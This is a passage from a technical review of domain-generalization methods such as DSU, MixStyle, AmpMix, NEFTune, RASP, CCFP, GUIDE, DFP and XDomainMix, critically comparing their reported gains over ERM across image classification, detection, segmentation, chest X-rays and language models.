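Feature noise, like many other methods, does not consistently beat ERM. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (Qiao and Low, 2024) finds no clear evidence that existing methods outperform ERM across standard benchmarks, and cites several earlier studies with similar results. Its theory shows that, in a simplified linear setting, wrong labels in the training data make ERM rely more on misleading features, while some methods that use domain labels resist this. This advantage appeared in synthetic data but did not carry over reliably to real benchmarks with pretrained networks. Qiao and Low suspect that misleading features harm ERM less in practice than the theory assumes.

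The conclusion is weaker for small networks. In the ResNet-18 table of Zhu and colleagues, 19 of the 26 earlier methods have a higher average than ERM, eight of them by more than one point. Some methods also clearly outperform ERM with a ResNet-50. *SETA* lists SWAD at 66.9% and ERM at 63.3% over the five DomainBed datasets. SWAD needs no domain labels, and its reported gain on these benchmarks is larger than DSU's.

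The original finding still motivates research, including *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), a similar investigation of models that combine several kinds of input. The baseline has become stronger, however. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), a linear classifier trained with ERM on features from large pretrained networks reached the following average accuracy (%) on PACS.

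| Pretrained network | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 95.0 | 96.7 | 98.6 |
| DINOv2, trained on images without labels | 87.6 | 93.8 | 96.1 |

With the largest CLIP model, ERM misclassifies only 1.4% of the images, so no method can repeat DSU's gain of 5.1 points. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) reports the same tendency for several methods and networks. When a linear classifier on the pretrained features is already accurate, the advantage of leading methods often shrinks to nearly zero or becomes a loss. One example is a Swin transformer trained with MIRO, which keeps features close to their pretrained values.

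*Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (2025), however, reports that its method averages 79.0% accuracy over the five DomainBed datasets with a strong CLIP network, against 74.3% for ERM. Large gains are therefore still possible on the harder benchmarks, although this one was reported by the method's proposers and depends on how well they trained ERM.

High scores on PACS may also be weak evidence of performance on unseen domains. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues that the standard benchmarks are too easy for networks such as CLIP, whose training data may already include the test domains. Sketches, for example, are not a new domain for a network trained on thousands of captioned sketches. These recent results all concern other methods, and no large comparison seems to have tested whether SFA or DSU improves the performance of CLIP or DINOv2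 on the same benchmarks.

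## Results in detection, segmentation, medical imaging and pretrained transformers

Many of the disagreements over image classification arose because researchers compared scores from different pipelines. In *Rethinking Feature Perturbation in Single-Source Domain Generalization*, Benelmostafa and Baroud (2026) avoided this problem by training the same small object detector with each of nine feature perturbations and with none. All nine raised accuracy on unseen drawing styles, but only two raised it in unseen weather.

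### Detection in unseen styles and weather

An object detector draws a box around each object and names its class. Benelmostafa and Baroud used YOLO26-nano, which has about 2.5 million parameters, and perturbed its features at three early layers. They applied the perturbations with probability 0.35 during training and turned them off during testing. For the style test, they trained the detector on 5,011 photographs from Pascal VOC and tested it on photographs from another collection, COCO, and on clip art and watercolours. For the weather test, they trained it to find damaged insulators on power lines using about 1,120 clear-weather photographs, then tested it on images with simulated snow, rain or fog.

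The table gives mean average precision (%). A predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half the area the two cover together.

| Method | What it changes | VOC (source) | Unseen styles | Clear (source) | Snow | Rain | Fog | Unseen weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Nothing | 25.4 | 6.20 | 71.2 | 43.3 | 52.5 | 45.4 | 47.07 |
| DSU | Channel statistics | 25.0 | 7.57 | 68.1 | 47.1 | 49.8 | 40.7 | 45.87 |
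| MixStyle | Channel statistics | 25.7 | 7.97 | 64.7 | 44.5 | 48.7 | 43.2 | 45.47 |
| Normalization Perturbation | Channel statistics | 25.2 | 6.87 | 68.8 | 45.7 | 47.9 | 40.4 | 44.67 |
| CCFP | Channel statistics, learned | 27.6 | 7.97 | 67.1 | 42.6 | 45.8 | 38.6 | 42.33 |
| EFDM | Whole distribution of values | 24.0 | 7.40 | 62.9 | 40.7 | 50.2 | 42.4 | 44.43 |
| FIESTA | Fourier amplitude | 26.5 | 7.77 | 71.2 | 40.5 | 51.9 | 45.9 | 46.10 |
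| UniFreqSDG | Fourier amplitude, learned | 26.9 | 8.17 | 67.4 | 44.4 | 54.2 | 38.7 | 45.77 |
| AmpMix | Fourier amplitude | 27.8 | 8.53 | 69.8 | 46.3 | 53.4 | 45.4 | 48.37 |
| DISP | Fourier phase | 27.8 | 9.00 | 72.2 | 45.1 | 55.8 | 45.2 | 48.70 |

The two methods that beat ERM in bad weather both modify the Fourier transform of each feature channel, which represents the channel as a sum of waves across the image. AmpMix changes the strength of these waves, and Benelmostafa and Baroud's DISP shifts their positions.

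DSU's gain in the style test comes almost entirely from watercolours, where its score rose from 4.7 to 8.7. It gained 0.1 points on clip art and nothing on COCO. The watercolour set contains only six of the twenty classes, and no method scored above 11 on any target, so even the best detector would have little practical use.

In fog, DSU, MixStyle and Normalization Perturbation all lowered the insulator detector's score, by 2.2 to 5.0 points. Normalization Perturbation doubled the fog score of Fan and colleagues' detector, but that detector had a much lower baseline and so more room to improve. The insulator detector is also very small and started from random weights, and the perturbations seem to have made its task harder to learn. Even in clear weather, DSU lowered the score by 3.1 points and MixStyle by 6.5. MixStyle narrowed the gap between clear and bad weather from 24.1 points to 19.2,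 but only because it lowered the score more in clear weather than in bad.

A lack of variety in the source data may also have contributed. A batch of insulator photos taken in clear weather contains little that resembles fog, so DSU has little relevant variation to copy.

The ranking of the methods is uncertain. Benelmostafa and Baroud report results for several settings only for AmpMix and DISP. The style scores in the table match the best of four settings for AmpMix and the best of eight for DISP, judged on the target domains. AmpMix averages between 6.8 and 8.1 with its other three settings, in the same range as DSU and MixStyle. Choosing the best setting cannot directly explain the weather gains, because the sweeps used the style data. But those gains are only 1.3 and 1.6 points, on about 320 test images and without error bars.

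The study covers one tiny detector and two benchmarks, and it proposes one of the methods it compares. It also applies every method at the same three layers, whereas DSU normally acts at six positions with probability 0.5. The results therefore show that these methods can fail under weather shift, but not how well each would do with its recommended settings.

### Measuring how the features move

Benelmostafa and Baroud also measured what each perturbation does to the features. Let $F$ be the clean features of an image, arranged as a matrix with a row for each channel and a column for each position, and let $F'$ be the perturbed features and $\Delta=F'-F$. They compute four numbers:

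- *Feature displacement* is the relative size of the change, $D_F=\lVert\Delta\rVert/\lVert F\rVert$.
- *Relational displacement* is the relative change in how channels vary together. With $R(F)=FF^{\top}/n$ for $n$ positions, it is $D_R=\lVert R(F')-R(F)\rVert/\lVert R(F)\rVert$.
- The *task-region ratio* $\Theta_{\text{Task}}$ is the relative displacement in the background divided by the relative displacement inside the objects' boxes.
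- *Subspace deviation* $\Theta_{\text{Subspace}}$ is the share of $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ that lies outside the main directions of the clean features. The number of main directions is one fifth of the number of channels.

Multiplying all features by 1.1, for example, gives $D_F=0.1$, $D_R=1.1^2-1=0.21$ and $\Theta_{\text{Task}}=1$. White noise spreads evenly over all directions, so its subspace deviation averages about 0.8. The nine perturbations ranged from 0.40 to 0.68, and DSU had the highest value in both settings. None of the nine is white noise, so the study does not test SFA-S.

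The more successful methods tended to lie in a limited region of these four measures. Benelmostafa and Baroud present this as a hypothesis and hope that researchers might one day use it to choose a perturbation without target data. That is still far off, because some methods in their results have similar measurements but very different scores, as the next table shows.

| Test | Method | $D_F$ | $D_R$ | $\Theta_{\text{Task}}$ | $\Theta_{\text{Subspace}}$ | Score on targets |
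|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | DISP | 0.159 | 0.198 | 1.143 | 0.575 | 9.00 |
| Style | Normalization Perturbation | 0.168 | 0.203 | 1.165 | 0.631 | 6.87 |
| Weather | AmpMix | 0.338 | 0.488 | 1.331 | 0.403 | 48.37 |
| Weather | CCFP | 0.344 | 0.503 | 1.298 | 0.421 | 42.33 |

In the style test, DISP was the best of the nine perturbations and Normalization Perturbation the worst. In the weather test, AmpMix came second and CCFP last. A likely reason is that none of the four measures compares the perturbation's direction with that of the real shift, and of two equally large perturbations, one can point towards fog and the other away from it.

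Increasing the strength of DISP from 0.1 to 0.9 raised the feature displacement from 0.158 to 0.534, while the reported average precision, which includes the source domain, fell from 13.7 to 10.4. On the three unseen targets alone, the score fell from 9.0 to 6.1, slightly below ERM's 6.2. Strong perturbation therefore removed the whole benefit, unlike in the SFA-S experiments on Digits-DG, where even extreme noise kept most of the gain.

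The amount of displacement does not explain this drop by itself. At a strength of 0.5, DISP moved the features by 0.39 and scored 6.1, whereas MixStyle moved them by 0.36 and scored 8.0. Shifting the waves by different amounts breaks up a channel's spatial pattern, which a detector needs to locate objects, while MixStyle rescales the pattern but leaves it in place.

### Segmentation, person retrieval and corrupted images

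Segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, so it also depends on spatial detail. Li, Dai and colleagues trained a ResNet-101 segmentation network on street scenes from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* and tested it on Cityscapes, which contains real street photographs taken mostly in Germany. The score is mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the area where both prediction and truth assign a class, divided by the area where either does, averaged over all classes.

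| Change to the channel statistics | mIoU (%) |
|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 37.0 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 1 | 38.2 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 39.8 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.01 | 40.1 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.001 | 38.9 |
| Gaussian noise, average spread for all channels | 39.3 |
| MixStyle | 40.3 |
| Uniform noise, own spread for each channel | 41.6 |
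| Gaussian noise, own spread for each channel (DSU) | 43.1 |

DSU gained 6.1 points, and scaling the noise to each channel accounts for more than half of that. The smaller differences are less certain. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 hardly changes the features and raised accuracy by only 0.1 points on PACS, yet here it gained 1.9. Some of that gain may be variation between runs, for which there are no error bars. DSU's gain is about three times as large, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

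As in the insulator experiment, the training data come from a single source, but the game includes a wide range of driving scenes, and the differences between them give DSU more useful variation to copy. The same explanation fits the results on person retrieval, where a network searches for pictures of the same person taken by other cameras. When Li, Dai and colleagues trained on Market1501 and tested on DukeMTMC, DSU raised mean average precision from 25.8% to 32.0%. In the opposite direction, it rose from 26.7% to 32.4%. MixStyle reached about 28% in both cases. Each dataset contains pictures from several cameras, so the batch spread includes differences between cameras even without camera labels.

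DSU also reduced the error of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and digital noise, to ImageNet photographs. The error, measured relative to that of an older network, AlexNet, fell from 76.2% to 73.4%. The largest improvement was on pixelated images, from 76% to 65%, while the error on foggy images fell only from 67% to 66%. APR, which recombines the Fourier amplitudes and phases of images, reached 65.0% without feature noise and 64.1% with DSU. On this benchmark, altering the images with APR therefore helped much more than adding noise to the features, and DSU helped less when combined with APR than on its own.

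### Chest X-rays

In medical imaging, the best-documented experiment adds noise to pixels rather than to learned features. In *Noise Injection*, Mai and Hall (2025) trained a classifier on 509 chest X-rays to distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonia. During training, they applied Gaussian noise, speckle, Poisson noise or randomly placed black and white dots to the images. They froze the pretrained ResNet-50 and trained only the layers after it.

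In each experiment, all the COVID-19 images came from one dataset and all the pneumonia images from another. A network can therefore do well by recognising the dataset instead of the disease. The external test images came from other datasets, where this shortcut is unreliable. The table gives the mean AUROC over 31 runs. AUROC is the probability that a random pneumonia image receives a higher pneumonia score than a random COVID-19 image.

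| Sources (COVID-19, pneumonia) | Same sources, no noise | Same sources, noise | External, no noise | External, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIMCV, PadChest (both Spain) | 0.886 | 0.858 | 0.827 | 0.879 |
| V2-COV19-NII (Germany), NIH (USA) | 0.925 | 0.905 | 0.747 | 0.774 |
| V2-COV19-NII (Germany), PadChest (Spain) | 0.999 | 0.971 | 0.721 | 0.768 |
| BIMCV (Spain), NIH (USA) | 0.895 | 0.790 | 0.661 | 0.713 |

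Noise raised the external score and lowered the score on the original sources for all four pairs. The largest drop was 0.105, for the last pair. Part of this drop may be harmless. The AUROC was 0.999 on the German and Spanish images but 0.721 elsewhere, which suggests that the classifier mainly recognised the dataset. If noise hides the traces of a particular scanner, it removes a shortcut that works on the original sources but not on external images.

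The external gains are also less useful in practice than they look. For the German and American pair, the noise improved the ordering of the scores but not the decisions at the chosen threshold. Accuracy on external images was 72.6% without noise and 72.3% with it, and in both cases the classifier labelled 88% of the external COVID-19 images as other pneumonia.

Because the ResNet was frozen, the pixel noise acted on the trainable layers as a kind of feature noise. For weak Gaussian pixel noise $\varepsilon$ with variance $\sigma^2$,

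$$F(x+\varepsilon)\approx F(x)+J\varepsilon,\qquad \operatorname{Cov}(J\varepsilon)=\sigma^2JJ^{\top},$$

where $J$ contains the derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. The noise is strongest in the feature directions that respond most to such changes in an image. White feature noise lacks this shape. It would be easy to compare the two with the same frozen network, but no published study seems to have done so on chest X-rays.

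The medical evidence for feature noise is limited. Apart from the Camelyon17 results, there is *ConStyX*, but it combines class-shaped noise with a second signal, so its results do not isolate the effect of the noise.

### Noise on the patch embeddings of vision transformers

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Isotropic Embedding Perturbations for Robust Vision Language Encoders*, propose Aether, which adds noise to a vision transformer's patch vectors, or embeddings, before its main layers process them. If $Z$ holds the embeddings, including the information about each patch's position, training replaces them with

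$$\tilde Z=\sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,Z+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\,\eta,\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

The number $\bar\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller value means more noise. The formula comes from diffusion models, which generate images by learning to reverse a gradual blending with noise. Shrinking the embeddings makes room for the variance of the noise. If a feature has variance $v$, the blended feature has variance

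$$\bar\alpha v+(1-\bar\alpha),$$

which equals $v$ only when $v=1$. With $\bar\alpha=0.9$ and $v=0.25$, for instance, the variance rises to 0.325. The printed algorithm does not normalise the embeddings first, so it preserves their variance only if they happen to have the right scale. A network could also make the noise relatively weaker by enlarging its embeddings, much as it can with the white offset in SFA-S.

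Choi and colleagues argue that noise should be equally strong in all directions of the embedding space, and that pixel noise is not. The patch embedding is a linear map $P$, so white pixel noise with variance $\sigma^2$ becomes embedding noise with covariance $\sigma^2PP^{\top}$. They measured the ratio of the variance in the strongest direction to that in the weakest (the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the covariance) as 8.4 for pixel noise and 1.15 for noise added to the embeddings. The ratio for white noise is exactly 1, and the embedding noise probably exceeds it because the covariance was estimated from a finite sample.

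In the pilot experiment, embedding noise also gave higher accuracy than pixel noise, 82.25% against 80.17% on ImageNet and 80.89% against 79.33% on CUB, a dataset of bird species. This supports adding noise to embeddings, but it does not show that the improvement comes from the noise having equal strength in all directions. A better test would add noise with covariance $PP^{\top}$ directly to the embeddings and compare it with white noise of the same total strength.

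There is also a reason to doubt the argument. With the usual patches of 16 by 16 pixels and three colours, a ViT-B maps the 768 numbers in each patch to 768 features. Since the smallest eigenvalue is not zero, $P$ has an inverse, so white embedding noise is the same as pixel noise with covariance $\sigma^2(P^{\top}P)^{-1}$. This pixel noise is strongest in the patterns to which the embedding responds least. Real changes to an image also pass through $P$, but they need not be strongest in those patterns. Neither kind of noise is based on how the target differs from the source.

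Aether improves accuracy on ordinary test images fairly consistently. The table shows ImageNet accuracy (%) with and without it. Both cases use a standard training recipe that pastes, blends and alters images and randomly skips parts of the network.

| Network | Standard recipe | With Aether | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 78.85 | 79.42 | 0.57 |
| ViT-B | 81.17 | 82.25 | 1.08 |
| ViT-L | 84.71 | 85.35 | 0.64 |
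| SwinV2-L | 85.21 | 85.30 | 0.09 |
| CLIP | 84.10 | 84.37 | 0.27 |

For comparison, adding Manifold Mixup to the same recipe improved ViT-B by 0.15 points. Choi and colleagues list a gain of 1.32 points for CLIP, but 1.05 of those points come from the standard recipe. Convolutional networks gained little, 0.18 points for a ResNet-50 and 0.13 for a ResNet-26. Networks trained with Aether also did better on other tasks. Accuracy on two bird datasets rose by about 1.6 points, and box precision on COCO rose from 46.17 to 46.44. CLIP found the correct caption for an image 53.4% of the time, up from 52.1%, although the noise affected only its image encoder.

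None of these scores measures accuracy under domain shift. Choi and colleagues describe the networks as more robust, but their evidence consists of pictures. With 20 times the usual noise in the image, the attention maps of the network trained with Aether still resemble those for the clean image. With 50 times the noise, reconstructions from its late features remain recognisable. A plot of the loss around the trained weights shows a flatter minimum. Training with noise should help with noisy images, but these pictures don't show whether it helps with sketches or unfamiliar cameras. The main paper reports no accuracy on ImageNet-C or any other shifted test set, so Aether's value for domain generalisation is unknown.

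### Embedding noise in language models

Choi and colleagues took part of their inspiration from language models, which turn each token (a word or piece of a word) into an embedding. The best-known method of this kind is NEFTune, which Jain, Chiang and colleagues introduced in 2023. It adds uniform noise to the token embeddings while a pretrained model learns to follow instructions. As *Reasoning Bias of Next Token Prediction Training* (2025) restates it, the noisy embeddings are

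$$\tilde E=E+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{Ld}}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens, $d$ is the size of an embedding and the entries of $\varepsilon$ lie between −1 and 1. Each entry of $\varepsilon$ has variance $\frac13$, so the noise on the whole text has a typical length of $\alpha/\sqrt3$, whatever the length of the text. The noise on a single token has length $\alpha/\sqrt{3L}$. In a text four times as long, each token therefore receives half as much noise.

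According to *Instruction Finetuning DeepSeek-R1-8B Model Using LoRA and NEFTune* (2026), NEFTune raised LLaMA-2-7B's score on AlpacaEval, a test of how well a model answers instructions, from 29.79% to 64.69%. AlpacaEval does not compare performance on familiar and unfamiliar domains. The 2026 paper applies similar noise to a model that finds companies, dates and sums of money in financial text, but the training and test sentences come from the same dataset, so this experiment does not make that comparison either.

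Cen, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested NEFTune directly on shifted text in *Learning Perturbations to Extrapolate Your LLM*. They further trained three pretrained models on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and tested them on web pages, stories, computer code and German text. The table gives perplexity without and with NEFTune. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

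| Model | WikiText-2 | Web pages | Stories | Code | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 145 → 150 | 226 → 204 | 164 → 160 | 602 → 464 | 604 → 491 |
| Qwen3 | 97 → 95 | 156 → 129 | 120 → 113 | 40 → 27 | 174 → 127 |
| GPT-Neo | 78 → 77 | 110 → 68 | 101 → 102 | 55 → 26 | 189 → 131 |

NEFTune reduced perplexity on the unfamiliar text in 11 of 12 cases, and by more than half for GPT-Neo on code, but hardly changed it on WikiText-2. Cen and colleagues propose a rival method, so they had no reason to favour NEFTune. The generated text could still be poor, however. In one example, GPT-Neo trained with NEFTune continued a German passage about character encoding in a mixture of Spanish, English and Czech expressions.

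Reduced forgetting is a more likely explanation for NEFTune's results on German and computer code than simulated domain shift, because small random steps in embedding space are unlikely to turn English articles into either. Pretrained language models have already processed a great variety of text, and further training on Wikipedia can erase some of what they learned. Noise may reduce this damage without imitating any domain, just as it might keep an image classifier close to its ImageNet features. The rival method's results also fit this explanation. It had lower perplexity than NEFTune in most cases, but it trained only small added modules, at learning rates 40 to 100 times lower, which would also limit forgetting. Measuring each model's perplexity before the extra training would show how much of the performance with NEFTune was already present.

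In *Kill two birds with one stone*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2025) claim more explicitly that noise simulates domain shift. They trained a detector of AI-written text on scientific abstracts from arXiv and tested it on other kinds of writing and other text generators. The detector passes a text through RoBERTa, a frozen pretrained language model, and adds Gaussian noise to the resulting embeddings. To support their claim, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much distributions of embeddings differ. Adding noise to embeddings of Reddit texts changed their distribution about as much as switching from Reddit to WikiHow or to peer reviews. But the noise may change the distribution in a different direction than switching to WikiHow does, so this result does not show that the noisy Reddit embeddings resemble those of WikiHow texts.

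The accuracy results (%) are also mixed. The table compares the detector without noise, with Gaussian noise from a fixed distribution, and with noise whose mean and variance a reinforcement-learning agent adjusts during training.

| Test data | No noise | Fixed noise | Adjusted noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, ChatGPT | 64.8 | 67.5 | 96.0 |
| Reddit, ChatGPT | 63.1 | 66.0 | 89.6 |
| arXiv, Davinci | 94.7 | 94.0 | 89.5 |
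| Peer reviews, Davinci | 60.6 | 70.2 | 82.4 |
| Average | 70.8 | 74.4 | 89.4 |

The results without noise come from a table of accuracies, but the other two columns come from a table whose scores are labelled AUROC. Most of the scores that appear in both tables are identical, so the AUROC label is probably a mistake. The accuracy table lists 77.6 for adjusted noise on peer reviews, which would lower that method's average to 88.2.

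Fixed noise gained 3.6 points on average, mostly on peer reviews. Adjusted noise gained far more on unfamiliar kinds of writing but lost 5.2 points on arXiv abstracts from a different generator, the test closest to the training data. Likewise, the X-ray classifier did better on data far from its training data and worse on data near it. The agent's reward is based on low training loss and doesn't use the target texts, so it is unclear why its choices suit those texts so well.

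Another alternative to random noise is *adversarial* noise, which is chosen during training to raise the loss as much as possible. *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) reports that adversarial noise consistently beat the baselines at detecting Arabic sarcasm and judging whether one sentence follows from another when the test text came from a different source than the training text.

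## Learned perturbations and methods that use domain labels

Adversarial noise differs from random noise in its direction. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $k$ features. A small step of length $\rho$ along $g$ raises the loss by about $\rho\lVert g\rVert$, whereas a step of the same length in a random direction typically changes it by $\rho\lVert g\rVert/\sqrt k$. With 512 features, the random step has about 4% of the effect. But real domains may not differ in the direction that raises the loss most, and a long step in that direction can change a horse's features into those of a dog. Researchers have therefore tried several ways of choosing the direction, some of which need domain labels.

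### Style changes that mislead the network

Kim and Han (2023), in *Randomized Adversarial Style Perturbations for Domain Generalization*, apply adversarial steps to channel statistics. For a picture of a horse, their method, RASP, works as follows:

1. Draw a wrong class at random, such as "dog".
2. Compute how the loss for the answer "dog" depends on the mean and standard deviation of each channel.
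3. Move each of these statistics by a small fixed amount in the direction that makes "dog" more likely.
4. Repeat up to five times, but stop once the predicted probability of "horse" falls below 0.8.
5. Train the network to answer "horse" for the altered features.

In symbols, a step for the means is

$$\mu_{t+1}=\mu_t-\epsilon\,\lVert\mu_0\rVert\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{\mu_t}\ell_{\text{wrong class}}\big).$$

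In a layer with 64 channels, five steps at the default $\epsilon=2/255$ change each mean by at most 31% of the typical mean. These changes are coordinated across channels, so they add up along one direction, whereas DSU draws each channel's change independently.

RASP also runs a clean copy of each image through the network. After an altered block, it blends the normalised features of the two copies, then restores the altered style, which helps preserve the content.

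With a ResNet-18, RASP raised average accuracy over ERM by 6.4 points on PACS, 3.4 on OfficeHome and 4.3 on DomainNet. With a ResNet-50, it gained 2.7 points on OfficeHome and 3.2 on DomainNet. On photographs, accuracy fell by 1.5 points on PACS and by about one point on DomainNet. Random noise did not help on photographs either.

Kim and Han did not test steps of equal size in random directions, so it is unclear how much of these gains comes from using an adversarial direction. On PACS, RASP scored 84.7%, one point more than a version of MixStyle that uses domain labels. Without the blending step, RASP scored 83.7%, the same as that version of MixStyle.

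Their experiments are also relevant to choosing the strength of a perturbation without domain labels. The table gives accuracy (%) on OfficeHome with a ResNet-18.

| Step size $\epsilon$ | Source validation | Average over targets | Clipart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5/255 | 83.9 | 66.6 | 53.2 |
| 1/255 | 84.2 | 67.4 | 55.4 |
| 2/255 | 83.5 | 67.3 | 57.6 |
| 3/255 | 83.3 | 66.8 | 58.2 |

Pooled validation on the source domains would select 1/255, which is also best on average over the targets. This choice would lose 2.8 points on clipart, the hardest target.

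### Learned shifts with a consistency constraint

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Cross Contrasting Feature Perturbation for Domain Generalization*, train the perturbation itself. Their method, CCFP, passes every image through two copies of a pretrained network, which then train separately. The second copy contains modules at five early positions that change the channel statistics:

$$x'=(\sigma+\gamma)\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+\mu+\beta.$$

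DSU would draw the changes at random. In CCFP, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are parameters, and training alternates between two steps:

1. Adjust only $\gamma$ and $\beta$, so that the two copies' features differ more in style. The measure of style is the Gram matrix, which records how strongly each pair of channels responds together.
2. Update both copies, including $\gamma$ and $\beta$, so that they classify the images correctly and make similar predictions.

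The consistency constraint requires similar predictions, which discourages shifts that change the class. Neither step uses domain labels. At test time, only the second copy makes predictions, and its modules stay on.

The formula as printed contains no random draw, so at any moment $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the same for all images and vary only as they change during training. The later layers can also adapt to a shift that remains at test time, so CCFP may act partly as a slightly larger network rather than simulate new domains.

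Li, Zhang and colleagues reran ERM and DSU on PACS with a ResNet-50. ERM scored 83.6%, DSU 84.1% and CCFP 86.6%. When they gave DSU CCFP's two-network design and consistency constraint, it scored 85.5%. Those additions therefore account for 1.4 points of CCFP's 2.5-point lead over DSU, which leaves 1.1 points for the learned shift. Removing the constraint from CCFP lowered its score by only 0.6 points.

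Tuning may account for part of the gain over ERM. CCFP's 86.6% equals its average after a search over 20 settings, while the rerun of ERM scored 1.9 points below DomainBed's tuned ERM. Over all seven DomainBed datasets, which include two sets of altered digits, CCFP averaged 67.7% and DomainBed's ERM averaged 66.6%. A learned shift also may not suit every target; CCFP, for example, came last in the bad-weather detection test.

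### Guessed domains, and what true labels are worth

Thomas and Ghadiyaram add information about the domain instead of noise. Their method, GUIDE, computes features of each training image with a frozen diffusion model and groups the images into at most 200 clusters, or pseudo-domains. A regression translates the average features of an image's cluster into a vector in the feature space of a ResNet-50. The classifier receives this vector alongside the image's own features. For a test image, GUIDE uses the vector of the nearest cluster.

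Diffusion models' features can separate styles well because the models are not trained to classify objects. On PACS, clusters of features from one such model, DiT, had a normalised mutual information of 0.85 with the official domains, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Clusters of ResNet-50 features reached 0.59.

Across the five usual DomainBed datasets, GUIDE with Stable Diffusion features averaged 65.9% accuracy, compared with 63.7% for ERM. Its largest gain over ERM was 4.3 points, on TerraIncognita. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the choice of how many clusters to use depended on test accuracy.

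Good clusters alone are not enough. With the DiT clusters on PACS, appending the cluster averages raised accuracy by only 0.5 points without translation, compared with 3.3 points when they were first translated by the regression. A closer match with the official domains also does not guarantee a larger gain. On TerraIncognita, clusters from DiT and from MAE, a network trained to fill in hidden parts of images, matched the camera locations about equally badly, but GUIDE gained 1.2 points with DiT and 3.2 with MAE.

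The control experiment on OfficeHome used the true domains instead of clusters and gained about 3 points over the strongest baseline. This is one estimate of what domain labels are worth, but it combines several effects:

- The summary vectors came from a diffusion model, so the classifier had access to a second pretrained network as well as to the labels.
- The true domains are few, while GUIDE can use up to 200 clusters. The comparison therefore changes the number of groups as well as their accuracy.
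- The labels supplied an extra input to the classifier. Their value for choosing the direction of noise could be larger or smaller.

Thomas and Ghadiyaram also do not name the baseline, so the advantage of true labels over guessed ones is unclear. If the baseline was ERM, at 67.2%, the control run scored about 70.2%, which is 1.6 points above GUIDE's 68.6% with guessed domains. If it was MIRO, the best of the earlier methods in their comparison at 70.5%, the gap was 4.9 points. They ran the control on only one dataset.

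### Noise on the features that reveal the domain

Gao and colleagues' theory favours randomising features that vary between domains but do not help to identify the class. Domain labels make the first half of this task easier, because a classifier trained to recognise the domain shows which features differ. Wang, Zhang and Zhou, in *Domain Feature Perturbation for Domain Generalization* (2024), use this idea to shape Gaussian noise. Their method, DFP, adds a domain classifier to the main network and makes two passes for each batch. The first pass computes the gradient of the domain classifier's loss $L_d$ with respect to each feature $z_i$. The second adds noise with standard deviation

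$$\sigma_i=\epsilon\,\frac{\lvert\partial L_d/\partial z_i\rvert}{\lVert\nabla_z L_d\rVert}$$

and updates the network to recognise both the class and the domain. If the gradient for three features is $(3,4,0)$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the standard deviations are 0.06, 0.08 and 0. The third feature has no influence on the domain prediction and receives no noise.

Of these methods, only DFP was compared with white noise by its proposers. The table gives accuracy (%) on PACS with a ResNet-18.

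| Method | Art | Cartoon | Photo | Sketch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.9 | 72.7 | 95.8 | 74.1 | 80.1 |
| White noise | 79.6 | 75.3 | 95.4 | 74.8 | 81.3 |
| DFP | 80.6 | 75.8 | 96.2 | 79.3 | 83.0 |

DFP beats white noise by 1.7 points, mostly because of its results on sketches. However, the white-noise run used a fixed learning rate, while DFP's score appears to come from the main experiment. In another ablation with that fixed learning rate, DFP averaged 82.2%, which would reduce the margin to 0.9 points. DFP's lead over ERM also depends on which ERM baseline is used, since an earlier benchmark study reports 81.5%.

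The two kinds of noise also had very different strengths. The squares of the $\sigma_i$ add up to $\epsilon^2$, so the noise in a layer has a typical length of $\epsilon$, however many features the layer contains. An early layer of a ResNet-18 has about 200,000 features. If their typical size is 1, the feature vector has a length of about 450, and noise with $\epsilon=0.2$, the largest value tested, is less than 1/2000 as long. White noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each feature would be about 450 times as long as the noise with $\epsilon=0.2$.

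If the code follows the printed formula, DFP's noise can hardly disturb such a layer. Some of the gain may then come from also training the network to recognise domains. A run with the domain classifier but without the noise would test this, but Wang, Zhang and Zhou don't report one. DFP also gained 1.4 points over ERM on OfficeHome and 1.9 on TerraIncognita, so the benefit is not confined to PACS.

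### Swapping the parts that identify the domain

A feature that reveals the domain may also help to identify the class, as habitat does for wild animals. DFP adds noise to it regardless. XDomainMix, the feature-mixing method of Liu and colleagues, scores each feature for both purposes. The class score is the feature's value multiplied by the derivative of the correct class's output, and the domain score uses a domain classifier in the same way. Thresholds on the two scores divide the features into four parts:

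| | Reveals the domain | Does not reveal the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the class | Blend with an image of the same class from another domain | Keep |
| Does not identify the class | Blend with an image of a different class from another domain | Keep |

For a painted horse, the method might leave a feature that responds to the mane unchanged and blend one that responds to brushstrokes with the corresponding feature of a photographed dog. With probability 0.2, it also sets the features in the top left cell to zero. The result keeps the label "horse".

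XDomainMix scored 80.9% on Camelyon17, 10.6 points more than ERM and 11.3 more than DSU. With ten runs per method, these leads are between four and six standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The gains over ERM were smaller on the other datasets, at 3.6 points on FMoW, 2.1 on TerraIncognita, 0.9 on PACS and 0.2 on DomainNet. The comparison with DSU is more reliable because Liu and colleagues ran DSU themselves. XDomainMix beat it by at least 0.9 points on all five datasets.

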